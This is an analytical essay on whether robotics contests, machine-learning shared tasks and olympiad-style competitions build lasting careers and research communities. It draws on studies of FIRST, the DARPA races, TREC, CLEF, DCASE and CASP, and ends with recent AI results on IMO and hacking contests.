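In the contests run by the charity FIRST, pupils work with adult mentors to build a robot that competes against other teams' robots at set tasks. FIRST estimates that its programmes reached more than 668,000 young people worldwide in 2022–23. In 2011 it hired researchers at Brandeis University to find out what participants went on to do. *The FIRST® Longitudinal Study*, by Meschede, Warfield and colleagues, reports the results after ten years.

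The researchers sampled more than 200 established teams in ten US states and recruited 822 pupils who had just joined FIRST. Because it started with newcomers, the study included people who soon lost interest, whom the surveys of hacking contests mostly missed. The comparison group was 451 pupils from mathematics and science classes in the same schools and organisations. The average age was 14. Both groups answered a survey in autumn 2012 or 2013, and the researchers contacted them again every spring. At the last survey, 551 of the FIRST group (67%) and 371 of the comparison group (82%) replied.

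| Outcome | FIRST group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Majored in any STEM subject | 83% | 61% |
| Majored in engineering or computer science | 61% | 26% |
| Working in a STEM field | 63% | 42% |
| Median annual pay | $59,500 | $45,000 |

STEM here means science, technology, engineering and mathematics, plus the health professions. The degree figures cover people who had chosen a major by their fourth year of college. The job figures are more provisional, because only 60% of respondents were employed and many others were still studying. If the job question applied only to employed respondents, the 63% and 42% are based on about 550 people. The difference in pay could be due to chance.

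The two groups differed most in which technical subjects they chose. According to the table, about 22% of the FIRST group and 35% of the comparison group majored in a STEM subject other than engineering or computer science, often biology or health. Some of the extra engineers in the FIRST group may therefore be people who would otherwise have become biologists or nurses. That shift would still matter to a charity that wants more engineers, but it would add less to the total number of people in science and technology than to the number of engineers.

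### Keener before they joined

Brandeis University's *FIRST® 10 Year Longitudinal Study* (2024) explains why the researchers didn't assign pupils to teams by lottery. Teams usually accept everyone who wants to join, so there were too few spare applicants to form a control group, and the researchers thought it would seem unethical to turn interested pupils away for years. Pupils therefore chose whether to join, and those who did already differed from those who didn't.

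| At the start of the study | FIRST group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in STEM careers (out of 7) | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| A parent had worked in STEM | 49% | 41% |
| Parents thought STEM activities important | 92% | 75% |
| Female | 32% | 59% |
| Mostly A grades | 49.5% | 49.4% |

The equal grades suggest that the FIRST group wasn't simply more able. The researchers adjusted for sex, race, family income, honours courses and parents' support for STEM. When comparing choices such as college courses and majors, they also adjusted for pupils' initial interest in STEM.

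An earlier paper from the same project, *Do After-school Robotics Programs Expand the Pipeline into STEM Majors in College?* by Burack, Melchior and Hoover, shows how much this can matter. It covers the first 451 people to reach college. In their first year, 60% of the FIRST group and 26% of the comparison group were very interested in majoring in engineering. The odds of being very interested (the number who were, divided by the number who weren't) were about 4.4 times as high in the FIRST group, but 2.3 times as high after adjustment. Applied to the comparison group's 26%, the adjusted figure implies a gap of roughly 19 percentage points instead of 34. Nearly half of the original gap came from differences that existed before the students joined FIRST. The 63% and 42% for jobs appear to be unadjusted, so the true effect on jobs may also be much smaller than 21 points.

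The adjustment probably missed some of the difference too. The survey measured interest in STEM by combining pupils' ratings of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a pupil who loved biology and one who loved taking motors apart could get the same score. But a preference for machines might lead someone both to join a robotics team and to study engineering. Burack and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences like this could have influenced the results.

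Meschede and colleagues also compared the FIRST group with similar people in national surveys, and say the results support their findings. But they matched people on characteristics such as race, income and where they lived, not on their interest in engineering. About 20% of the national group majored in engineering, as did a similar share of the study's own comparison group, which the researchers take as a sign that their comparison group was a good one. This shows that the comparison pupils were typical, but those who joined a robotics team may have been more interested in engineering from the start.

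Another problem is that a third of the FIRST group dropped out of the study, compared with less than a fifth of the comparison group. More than half of the FIRST dropouts left in the first year, when pupils who disliked robotics may have quit both their team and the study. If the job percentages applied to everyone who replied, and nobody who dropped out worked in STEM, the shares would be 42% of the original FIRST group and 35% of the original comparison group, a gap of about 8 points before rounding. Some of the dropouts surely have technical jobs, so this assumption is too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on them.

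FIRST commissioned and helped fund the study, and its staff reviewed the reports and contributed to the analyses. The researchers worked at a university and reported some unwelcome results, including that FIRST had no measurable effect on teamwork, communication or problem-solving, which it also aims to teach. But the final report often presents differences between the groups as the "impact" of FIRST. The Overdeck Family Foundation's summary, *The FIRST Longitudinal Study*, more accurately calls the research correlational.

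The results are consistent with robotics teams turning some pupils into engineers, but also with teams mostly attracting pupils who would have become engineers anyway. The truth is probably a mixture. FIRST could learn more by holding a lottery among schools that want to start a team to decide which get money and mentors first. This would not require turning pupils away from existing teams.

### Do girls gain more?

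Meschede and colleagues conclude that FIRST has an especially strong effect on girls. The figures by sex in their slides on the tenth-year survey support this conclusion for degrees and pay but not for jobs.

| Outcome | Women, FIRST | Women, comparison | Men, FIRST | Men, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majored in engineering or computer science | 51% | 16% | 77% | 47% |
| Working in a STEM field | 58% | 39% | 69% | 49% |
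| Median annual pay | $62,000 | $43,000 | $56,500 | $49,000 |

The gap in engineering and computer science degrees between FIRST participants and other students was 35 points for women and 30 for men. In engineering alone, the gaps differed more. By the fourth year of college, 48% of women from FIRST had chosen engineering, compared with 12% of other women, a gap of 36 points. For men, the gap was 28 points (53% compared with 25%). The difference in pay between FIRST participants and other students was statistically significant only for women. But the gap in STEM employment was 19 points for women and 20 for men, so there is no sign that FIRST had a larger effect on whether women work in STEM than on whether men do.

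Selection may also be stronger among girls. Two thirds of the new FIRST members were boys, so the girls who joined may have differed more from other girls in their interest in engineering than the boys who joined differed from other boys. The gap between members and non-members would then be larger for girls even if the programme helped both sexes equally.

In the study, girls who helped to build the robot scored higher on all five measures of interest in STEM, but those who mainly raised money or gathered information for the team did not. Girls who were already keen may have asked to build, so this doesn't prove that building raised their interest. Still, mentors can give every girl a turn at building with little burden on the team.

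### Three races for driverless vehicles

The defence agency DARPA used its races to look for new people as well as new machines. A prize could attract people who had never worked for the military. In a report to Congress, DARPA connects the first race with Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

The Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005 were races over desert courses of 142 and 132 miles. The best vehicle in 2004 covered about seven miles. The Urban Challenge of 2007 was held in a mock city on a former air force base, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules and drive among other moving cars. The table combines figures from DARPA (2014), the journal article *DARPA Grand Challenge*, Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* and a Bloomberg feature republished by New Equipment Digest (2017).

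| Race | Teams that applied | Teams in the final | Teams that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | more than 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 195 | 23 | 5 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 89 | 11 | 6 |

DARPA announced the second race the day after the first, so within 18 months teams could apply what they had learned, and the best ones did. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went furthest in 2004. Its teams came second and third in 2005, behind Stanford University, and first in 2007, ahead of Stanford and a joint team from Virginia Tech and the company Torc Robotics.

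### From the races to Google

Google co-founder Larry Page attended the 2007 final. Two years later, he asked Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005, to set up a self-driving car project. Thrun's first five hires were Chris Urmson, Mike Montemerlo, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov, all of whom had taken part in the Urban Challenge, according to New Equipment Digest. When Google revealed the project in October 2010, it said it had gathered "some of the very best engineers from the DARPA Challenges" (quoted in the blog post *What Google's driving at*).

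Several of these people later left to start companies, and so did other competitors. The table is based on Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019), a list of companies with founders or leaders from the races, and on New Equipment Digest.

| Person | Part in the races | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson | Technical leader, Carnegie Mellon, 2007 | Google, then co-founder of Aurora |
| Bryan Salesky | Software lead, Carnegie Mellon, 2007 | Google, then co-founder of Argo AI |
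| Dave Ferguson | Planning lead, Carnegie Mellon, 2007 | Co-founder of Nuro |
| Jesse Levinson | Stanford team, 2007 | Co-founder of Zoox |
| Edwin Olson | MIT team, 2007 | Co-founder of May Mobility |
| Sertac Karaman and Albert Huang | MIT team, 2007 | Co-founders of Optimus Ride |
| Kyle Vogt | Student team from MIT, 2004 | Co-founder of Cruise |

Google's own project became the company Waymo, which in 2017 still employed at least eight people who had been involved in the races. Some of those who carried on had done badly at first. Vogt and other students built a pickup truck for the 2004 race, which no vehicle finished. Levandowski entered a self-driving motorcycle in a desert race, and Robohub recounts that it fell over after two seconds because he had forgotten to switch on a stabiliser. By 2007 he was on Stanford's team.

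A team can also stay largely together. Torc Robotics (2017) announced that most of the engineers from its 2007 team still worked there ten years later. That is high retention, but the claim comes from the company's own anniversary announcement, and these engineers had a business to stay with.

The share of all participants who built careers in the field is much harder to estimate. Shift Magazine names eleven people, of whom four competed at Carnegie Mellon, four at MIT and three at Stanford. The only other team on its list is Torc and Virginia Tech's. The magazine started with well-known companies and looked for links to the races, so it would have missed an engineer from a weaker team who took an ordinary job at a carmaker. Its list is therefore weak evidence that only strong university teams carried on. University teams often had dozens of members. If the 11 finalists in 2007 had just 20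 each, that would be 220 people, and another 78 teams never reached the final.

### Laboratories before, money afterwards

*Robots Assembling Machines* (2019), a paper about a later robotics contest, says that the DARPA races led to numerous start-ups. The paper also says that they "broadly established the research discipline of autonomous driving", which gives them too much credit. University laboratories had been developing the technology for decades, and several of the best-known competitors were already roboticists. Montemerlo earned his doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon in 2003, the year before the first race. Fortune (2017) reports that Urmson and Drew Bagnell, two of Aurora's three founders, met there as graduate students in 1999.

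Eight people on Google's team of about 15 also had past or current ties to Carnegie Mellon (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2010). One was Thrun, who had taught there before moving to Stanford. Some of the eight may never have entered a race, and Thrun might have found others through academic contacts even without the races.

The races did change what people thought was possible. Urmson recalls that in 2003 most roboticists considered a race of more than 100 miles too hard, but two years later five vehicles had finished one. The races also showed employers who had built machines that worked outside a laboratory, which publications alone might not have shown. So the races probably did less to bring these people into robotics than to turn their attention to cars and make them easy to recruit. They may have had more influence on undergraduates like Vogt, who had not yet chosen a career,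 but his story can't show what he would have done without them.

The field also needed someone to pay for the next stage. General Motors, Carnegie Mellon's main sponsor in 2007, filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and American carmakers were cutting their research. Larry Burns, who ran research and planning at General Motors at the time of the last race, says the industry's leaders expected self-driving cars to evolve by about 2030 to 2040. He credits Google's founders with speeding this up by at least ten years. Burns was a consultant to Waymo when he said this, and his estimate is a guess, but the timing supports his view that Google sped up development. Without a rich employer in 2009, many team members might have returned to other kinds of robotics.

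Anthony Tether, who ran DARPA during the races, said that Google brought the money once the teams had shown it could be done. If he is right, the contest and Google share the credit for the industry. DARPA wrote in 2014 that the effects of the races were not easy to quantify.

### Robots for disasters

DARPA tried a similar approach with the Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015. Teams had to develop robots that could help after a disaster by moving through a damaged site and handling objects. DARPA planned three events so that teams could apply the lessons of one to the next. After teams did well in the December 2013 trials, it made the final harder. DARPA hoped the contest would encourage commercial investment, as the driving races had.

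The evidence of commercial impact is weaker for the Robotics Challenge than for the Grand and Urban Challenges. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024), a paper about a contest for remotely controlled robots, lists the Grand and Urban Challenges among contests with commercial impact. It mentions the Robotics Challenge separately, as a contest with tasks similar to those of the Avatar XPRIZE. This only weakly suggests that the Robotics Challenge did less for industry, since the paper is not a study of what happened to the teams. A fair comparison would follow team members from all three contests for the same number of years.

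There are reasons to expect a disaster-robot industry to start more slowly than a self-driving car industry. In 2007, the best vehicles could already drive themselves through a mock city, and almost every household was a possible customer for a car. The disaster robots still relied on human operators, and few organisations buy rescue equipment in large numbers. *Robots Assembling Machines* argues more generally that substantial investment follows practical uses with economic value. An engineer who learned to make a robot walk or grip may therefore have had to wait longer for an industry that needed those skills, or take them into a different one.

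### A contest that comes back every year

RoboCup gives people a reason to return that a single large prize does not. Its long-term goals are set for 2050, as *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) notes, so a team could not meet them in a year or two. Besides football, it has leagues for rescue robots and for robots that help in the home. It also holds a research symposium and has junior leagues for school pupils, so someone could take part as a child, a student and then a professor.

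*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) recommends RoboCup as a model for other contests and puts its community at more than 1,000 people. Researchers set the rules and make them harder as robots improve. Teams also work together on simulators and other shared software, and companies have developed affordable robots for the leagues. A group that has invested in these robots and software can reuse much of them the next year. *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2009) names the variety of leagues as a key feature of RoboCup's early success.

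The figure of 1,000 does not show how many people come back or whether RoboCup brought them into robotics. As with the protein-structure contest CASP, many entrants may already belong to laboratories that work on the problem. A laboratory can also return every year with different students, as the hacking club ENOFLAG does.

Returning every year can hold back research if teams work mainly on winning. *RoboCup@Home* (2019), a review of more than eleven years of the household league, describes a conflict between the community's interest in better service robots and each participant's interest in a high rank. A team might gain more points by perfecting last year's methods than by trying a new one that could fail. *Robots Assembling Machines* calls robot football a "toy problem", but accepts that such contests build general skills and interest in robotics. Those benefits may be enough for an organiser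 who mainly wants to train people.

### Who can afford to enter

Whatever the format, far fewer people can enter a robotics contest than a Kaggle contest. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) says that orders of magnitude fewer people can enter robotics contests than contests in computer vision, where software interprets images. A vision contest needs clever graduate students, free software and suitable computers. A robotics team also needs a robot, sensors, a safe place to run it and someone who can keep it working. These requirements strengthen the selection effect, because most people who can enter already have access to a laboratory or a well-equipped school. They may also improve retention, since a team that has spent months building a robot has more to lose by stopping than someone who has uploaded a few predictions.

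*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023), a paper about a contest for flying robots, argues that large contests advance research but do less for education. Smaller ones let students design and build a complete system. Few students could have done that in the DARPA races, which needed full-sized vehicles and corporate sponsors. The final race alone had a budget of about $30 million.

Contests could admit more people by letting them use someone else's robot. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* describes BenchBot, a system in which people upload their code through a website and a laboratory runs it on a real robot and sends back the results. Someone without a workshop could then enter from anywhere. But they would miss building the machine, which was one of the activities most closely linked to later engineering and computer science degrees in the FIRST study.

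## Why do some machine-learning shared tasks grow into research fields?

Few shared tasks last long enough to build a community. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 249 medical image analysis contests from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 71% were first editions and only 6% were fifth or later editions. If the number of new contests stayed steady, the average contest ran about 1.4 times (1 / 0.71), or somewhat more if new contests were becoming more common.

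A few shared tasks last for decades. They usually have a regular workshop, data that anyone can reuse and laboratories that keep entering, but some contests had most of these things and still ended. In the tasks that lasted, organizers also kept finding new problems and people with the time to prepare data for them.

### A year in a shared task

*A decade of DCASE* (Mesaros, Serizel and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical calendar of DCASE, a contest in recognising everyday sounds. Researchers propose tasks, and a steering group picks several and announces them in January. Each task's organisers prepare recordings, labels and a baseline, which is a simple working system that gives newcomers a place to start. They publish these in March or April, and teams have about two months to build something better. Two to four weeks before the deadline, the organisers usually release new recordings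 without labels. Teams submit their system's answers with a report on how it works. The organisers score the answers and publish the results and reports together. DCASE also holds a yearly workshop with refereed papers.

Scoring is harder in contests for search engines. The oldest is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams get a collection of documents and a set of questions, and their software returns the documents it rates as most relevant to each question. Nobody can read the whole collection for every question, so NIST pools the teams' results and judges the documents they retrieved, according to its *About TREC*. If 30 teams each contribute 100 documents for a question, the assessors have at most 3,000 to read, and fewer if the results overlap. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. The entrants therefore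 help to make the data, because a wide range of systems will find more of the relevant documents.

Next, the teams write up their work. At CLEF, the European family of shared tasks, they publish unrefereed "working notes", and the organisers of each task write an overview that describes the data and compares the methods. *The Scholarly Impact of CLEF (2000–2009)*, by Tsikrika, Larsen and colleagues, reports that in its first ten years CLEF also invited teams to expand their notes into refereed papers for a book.

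Then the organisers call for new tasks. CLEF received 20 proposals for its 2025 labs, which are groups of related tasks, and accepted 14. According to Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, all 14 continued into the 2026 programme. For 2026, CLEF also added one new lab and brought back another that had run in 2020 and 2022.

### From TREC to CLEF

Before TREC, researchers tested search systems on small collections and scored them in different ways, so they couldn't tell which system worked best. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) report in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* that the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, had about 750,000 documents and attracted 25 groups. The number of groups had passed 100 by the time of Harman and Voorhees's overview, *TREC*. The 33rd TREC took place in November 2024,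 according to NIST's *Impact*.

Growth from 25 groups to 100 doesn't show how many of the 25 stayed. A published count of returning groups is hard to find, although compiling one from the proceedings would be fairly easy.

Rowe and colleagues, commissioned by NIST, instead estimated TREC's value in money. They compared what happened with an imagined world without TREC, and asked researchers in universities, companies and government what its data, methods and workshops were worth to them. According to NIST, researchers gained at least $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar that it and its partners invested. This estimate is rough at best, because respondents had to guess how their work would have gone without TREC, and people who valued it were probably more likely to answer. The benefits also went to researchers who used the free data but had never entered, so the ratio is weak evidence of whether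 TREC held a community together.

Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put US public support for research on search at about $29 million over two decades, a small sum for a government.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he told the evaluators that it had less influence on web search after the early 2000s, because its collections hadn't kept up with the search companies' own. NIST reports that search systems became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years. The web was also growing quickly then, so companies and universities would have had good reason to improve search even without a contest.

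CLEF began in 1997 as a track within TREC on searching for documents in a different language from the query. It became an independent European event in 2000, and its proceedings grew from 27 papers that year to 133 in 2009. Of the 809 papers in the 2002–2009 volumes, G.J.F. Jones co-wrote 29 and the University of Alicante produced 44. The ten most productive institutions account for up to a third of the total. One laboratory can publish several papers in a single year, but with totals this high, a core of groups almost certainly returned repeatedly.

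CLEF's 2025 attendance of 254 was a record only if the online meetings of 2020 and 2021 are excluded. Those meetings charged very little and had 618 and 673 attendees, but most of the extra people didn't stay once CLEF returned to a physical venue. Of the 254, 214 came in person and 71% were from Europe. The working notes reached a record 392 papers in 2025, while the refereed conference alongside them received only 14 ordinary submissions and accepted 6, so people evidently come to CLEF mainly for the shared tasks.

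### How sound recognition got a community

DCASE is a useful case because an earlier contest on the same subject had failed. In 2006 and 2007, the CLEAR evaluations included a task in detecting 12 kinds of non-speech sound. The task had two entries in the first year and five in the second, and did not continue after that. For the next few years, researchers mostly tested their systems on private recordings, so others couldn't check the results.

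The first DCASE challenge, in 2013, had 21 teams. One task was to identify the type of place where a 30-second recording was made. The organisers had collected 50 minutes of sound in ten types of place around London. The challenge was not held again until 2016, with help from a European research grant that paid for more data.

| Edition | Tasks and subtasks | Teams | Teams per task |
|---|---|---|---|
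| 2013 | 2 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 2016 | 4 | 66 | 16.5 |
| 2018 | 7 | 81 | 11.6 |
| 2020 | 7 | 138 | 19.7 |
| 2023 | 9 | 123 | 13.7 |

DCASE grew by adding tasks. The number of teams nearly doubled between 2016 and 2023, but the number of teams per task didn't rise. A small group organised DCASE at first and soon found the work unmanageable, so in December 2018 they invited outsiders to propose and run tasks. The newcomers brought in subjects such as animal calls, faulty machines and written descriptions of sounds.

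The workshop has also become less dependent on the contest. It attracts about 100 people and publishes about 50 papers a year. Until 2018, about 80% of the papers concerned contest entries, but since 2019 only about half have. Mesaros and colleagues estimate that the workshop publishes only about 15% of each year's papers on DCASE subjects. One large signal-processing conference had 65 such papers in 2024. They identify papers by title terms such as task names, so the total may include work by people with no connection to DCASE. Still, the field could probably continue without the contest, since its researchers publish mostly elsewhere.

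DCASE's organisers say that many of these researchers already worked on speech, music or related kinds of sound and knew one another. The contest therefore drew partly on an existing community, which may be one reason it reached a workable size so quickly. The organisers also kept some tasks going for years, which attracted returning teams, and offered easier ones that undergraduates could enter.

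Every edition of the DCASE challenge needs new data that is open to all but similar enough to the old data for results to be comparable. Teams often refine a known method because an original one might score lower. A workshop needs five to ten organisers, who tend to come from the same small pool already running the challenge. DCASE has a mailing list and a Slack channel, but both are fairly quiet outside the contest season. After ten years, much of this community still depended on a few volunteers and an annual deadline.

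### CASP, ImageNet and the Netflix Prize

CASP, the contest in predicting protein structures, has run every two years since 1994 and held its sixteenth round in 2024. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures a laboratory has worked out but not yet published. Teams predict each structure from the protein's amino acid sequence alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structure. Because the answers are unpublished, teams cannot tune their methods to them.

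In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the structures in the CASP contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. CASP continued after this success and gave more attention to harder problems, such as groups of proteins that fit together and RNA molecules. The field judges its progress by the contest's public record of what each method could do at each date.

The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained software on about 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best system got all five guesses wrong on 28% of photographs in 2010 and on about 2% in 2017. The organisers then closed the contest because there was little left to gain. Researchers kept using its dataset, and the 2012 result persuaded many of them to take up deep neural networks. The challenge had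 this effect with an average of only 20 to 30 participants a year, according to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025).

The Netflix Prize was a single contest. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. By June 2007, more than 20,000 teams had registered and about 2,000 had submitted predictions. A team that included researchers from AT&T won in 2009. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it in 2010 after a lawsuit over customers' privacy, and it withdrew the data. The winning methods remained available because Netflix had required the winners to publish them. Researchers also continued to work on recommendations, and they had an annual conference that had started in 2007 and didn't depend on Netflix.

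| Contest | When it ran | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | Yearly since 1992 | Test collections, scoring methods and offshoots such as CLEF |
| CASP | Every two years since 1994 | A record of blind predictions and a standard test |
| CLEF | Yearly since 2000 | Data in many languages and a self-funded association |
| CLEAR noise task | 2006 and 2007 | No further activity |
| Netflix Prize | Once, 2006–2009 | Published methods, but no contest or official dataset |
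| ImageNet challenge | Yearly, 2010–2017 | A widely used dataset and a change of methods |
| DCASE | 2013, then yearly from 2016 | Open datasets and an annual workshop |

The end of a contest therefore does not reliably show that it failed. ImageNet closed because entrants had largely solved its problem, and image recognition remained a large field. The two-year noise task also closed, after receiving seven entries in total.

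### Teams that register and never submit

Contests lose most of their potential community before the first deadline. In 2017, the WSDM Cup, a contest attached to a web search conference, included a task on detecting vandalism in Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit. No research community had formed around this problem, and the organisers hoped the task would start one. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) reports how many teams reached each stage.

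| Stage | Teams | Share of those signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the task | 95 | 100% |
| Replied when asked what kind of virtual machine they needed | 35 | 37% |
| Produced at least one run | 14 | 15% |
| Submitted successfully | 5 | 5% |

Only two teams had managed it by the original deadline, so the organisers added eight days. They attribute the high number of sign-ups to the conference's reputation, a mention on the technology site Slashdot and cash prizes from Adobe. But the task was hard, because teams had to process gigabytes of edits in near real time on a remote machine and beat a strong baseline.

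The cup's other task, on scoring facts about people, used the same submission platform. *Overview of the Triple Scoring Task at the WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) reports that 21 of the 52 registered teams (40%) made a valid submission, so the platform alone can't explain the losses in the vandalism task.

The share of registered teams that took part also differed between two tasks in LongEval, a CLEF lab on whether software keeps working well as its data ages. *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the first edition, 37 teams registered for the web search task and 14 took part (38%), while 25 registered for the task on judging the sentiment of texts and 4 took part (16%). By 2025 LongEval had two search tasks and none on sentiment. It had 19 teams that year, so the lab had continued even though most of the teams that registered for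 its first edition didn't take part.

The 19 teams were less independent than they sound. *Extended Abstract of LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy et al., 2025) cites twelve papers by participating teams. Nicola Ferro of the University of Padua co-wrote six of them, and members of LongEval's organising group co-wrote another three. One of those three has 19 authors, most of whom were probably students. Team names such as SEUPD2425 suggest that Padua enters a new class each academic year. Like the hacking club ENOFLAG, Padua can return every year even if none of its team members do.

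### Ups and downs between editions

Participation can also fall sharply and then recover. Since 2022, Huang and colleagues have run a contest to predict how people would rate the quality of artificial speech. It had 22 teams in 2022, 10 in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 24 in 2025.

These totals mean that at most 45% of the 2022 teams returned in 2023, when only ten teams entered. In 2025, at least 16 of the 24 teams had not taken part the year before, although some may have been earlier entrants returning after a break.

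Huang thinks that publicity mattered most. The organisers didn't promote the 2023 and 2024 contests on mailing lists or social media, and they put less work into an easy-to-use baseline than in 2022 and 2025. But the tasks also changed. Two of the three in 2023 came without official training data, which made them harder, and in 2025 the contest expanded from speech to music and other sounds, which gave more researchers a reason to enter. Four editions are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that a contest can survive one or even two bad years if the organisers are willing to try again.

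### Which explanations hold up?

Recurrence is partly what we mean by lasting, so it can't explain much by itself. The noise task ended after two runs, while DCASE continued despite skipping two years. Repeating the same task may even reduce interest in it. Tsikrika and colleagues found that citations to many CLEF tasks peaked in the second or third year and then fell. Some of the decline is because later papers had had less time to collect citations. But two tasks gained attention later, one after it switched from news broadcasts to conversational speech and the other after it adopted new photographs and scoring methods. CASP took on harder problems when its original one became easier, and DCASE gets new problems from its open call.

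A workshop with publications gives teams a reason to finish and a place to meet. All the long-lived contests discussed here have one, but it is clearly not enough. Of the medical contests that Reinke and colleagues reviewed, 66% took place at one large annual conference, yet most contests in the sample never reached a second or third edition. The noise task ran for only two years, although it had published proceedings in both.

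Open data is a more plausible explanation for a field's growth than for a contest's survival. *Advancing Chinese biomedical text mining with community challenges* (Zong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 tasks from six contest series and concluded that open, well-prepared data and active discussion gave contests a more lasting effect. The review presents this as a lesson from experience and didn't measure it. Some datasets were available only during the contest, so nobody could build on them later. In the medical sample, 81% of datasets were public, often with conditions attached, so open data was far more common than long-running contests. Researchers can also use open data without entering the contest, as many did with ImageNet.

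Laboratories help sustain a shared task because they can replace members who leave, and their professors can later offer to run tasks. The long-lived contests also survive with few teams. Medical contests had a median of 1,347 teams on Kaggle but typically fewer than 20 at most other venues, about as many as ImageNet had. Yet laboratories enter short-lived contests too. At least 16 of the 21 teams in the WSDM Cup's fact-scoring task included a university or research institute, but the cup moved on to other subjects the next year, so these teams had no new edition of the task to enter.

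The kind of funding seems to matter more than the amount. NIST pays staff to prepare TREC's data and judge the results. CLEF's association relies on contributions from its own community, and DCASE has relied on its members' research grants, with no dedicated budget for building its community. These modest sums support the next edition, while prize money draws attention to the current one. Adobe's prizes helped attract 95 teams to a task that only 5 completed, and the Netflix Prize ended once the company had paid for its result. Even a famous contest can run short of money for upkeep. In 2025, *Science* reported that CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

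The evidence fits a combination of several of these explanations. A shared task lasts if somebody has paid time to prepare the next dataset, if there is still something to discover about the problem, and if enough laboratories can publish papers from it. But TREC, CLEF, DCASE and CASP are well known because they lasted, and equally well-run contests may have disappeared without anyone writing their history. The medical review avoids this bias by also covering failures, but it doesn't test which features predicted survival. Someone could test this by recording the funding, data and venue of every first edition in the sample, then checking which contests were still running five years later.

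### Do citations show a community?

Tsikrika and colleagues found 9,137 citations to the 873 papers in CLEF's proceedings for 2000 to 2009, or about 10 each. But people can cite a contest's paper because they used its data, without ever having entered the contest or met anyone who did.

The objection is largely right. The organisers' overviews, which describe the data, made up 11% of the papers but received 30% of the citations. Their share rose from 3% for the 2000 volume to 55% for the 2009 one. Larsen (2019), in *The Scholarly Impact of CLEF 2010–2017*, concludes that many later citations must come from outside CLEF, because CLEF doesn't publish enough papers each year to account for them. The totals also depend heavily on the source. The 9,137 citations come from Google Scholar, while the database Scopus, which omits the first two volumes, lists only 905.

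Citations can still show that a contest was useful to a field. Participants wrote 86% of the papers, and those papers received 64% of the citations, so other researchers also paid attention to the entries. But many researchers could cite a dataset without entering the contest, and ImageNet had enormous influence with a few dozen participants a year.

Other records are better evidence of a community because they show people doing things together. Each CLEF participant paper comes from a team that finished the work. Groups also offer to run tasks, travel to the meeting and help pay for the association. These records don't give a retention rate, but a researcher could calculate one by matching author names across CLEF's annual working notes.

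It is unclear how much of a field's growth its contest caused. Huang notes that citations to papers on speech quality rose quickly after two contests in 2022, but companies were also releasing much better speech generators at the time, and their developers needed ways to test them. The same problem makes it hard to compare DCASE with its failed predecessor. Both contests dealt with everyday sounds, but deep learning had made such sounds much easier to recognise by the time DCASE returned in 2016. Even with better data and a better workshop, a contest in 2006 might have attracted only a handful of teams.

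## Do contests still sort people when AI can solve the problems?

A supervised exam such as the IMO still shows how good its contestants are, because they can't use AI in the exam room. Open online contests largely no longer do, at least at the top of their rankings, because AI can now solve nearly all the problems in many of them and organisers can't reliably tell who used it.

### How AI does in contests built for people

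In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Five human contestants scored 42, according to Dawn (2025). A year later, AI systems got full marks too. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect score for a model from the Chinese company RedNote, and *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports another for Huawei. Deedy Das, the investor who traced olympiad medallists, gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. All four scored 42, which only 7 of the 666 human contestants managed.

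AI has improved about as fast at hacking contests. The table's results for the AI model Claude come from its developer, Anthropic. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes NeuroGrid, a contest that the training company Hack The Box held for teams with and without AI. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026) covers BSidesSF, an annual contest in San Francisco, and *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) covers the Codegate final in Seoul.

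| Date | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | picoCTF | Claude solved 32 of 41 problems and came 297th of 10,460 teams |
| April 2025 | PlaidCTF | Claude solved nothing |
| November 2025 | NeuroGrid | The best team with AI solved 32 of 36 problems, the best human team all 36 |
| Early 2026 | BSidesSF | 16 teams solved everything; in 2025 only one had come close |
| July 2026 | Codegate final | An AI entrant came 18th in the general division |

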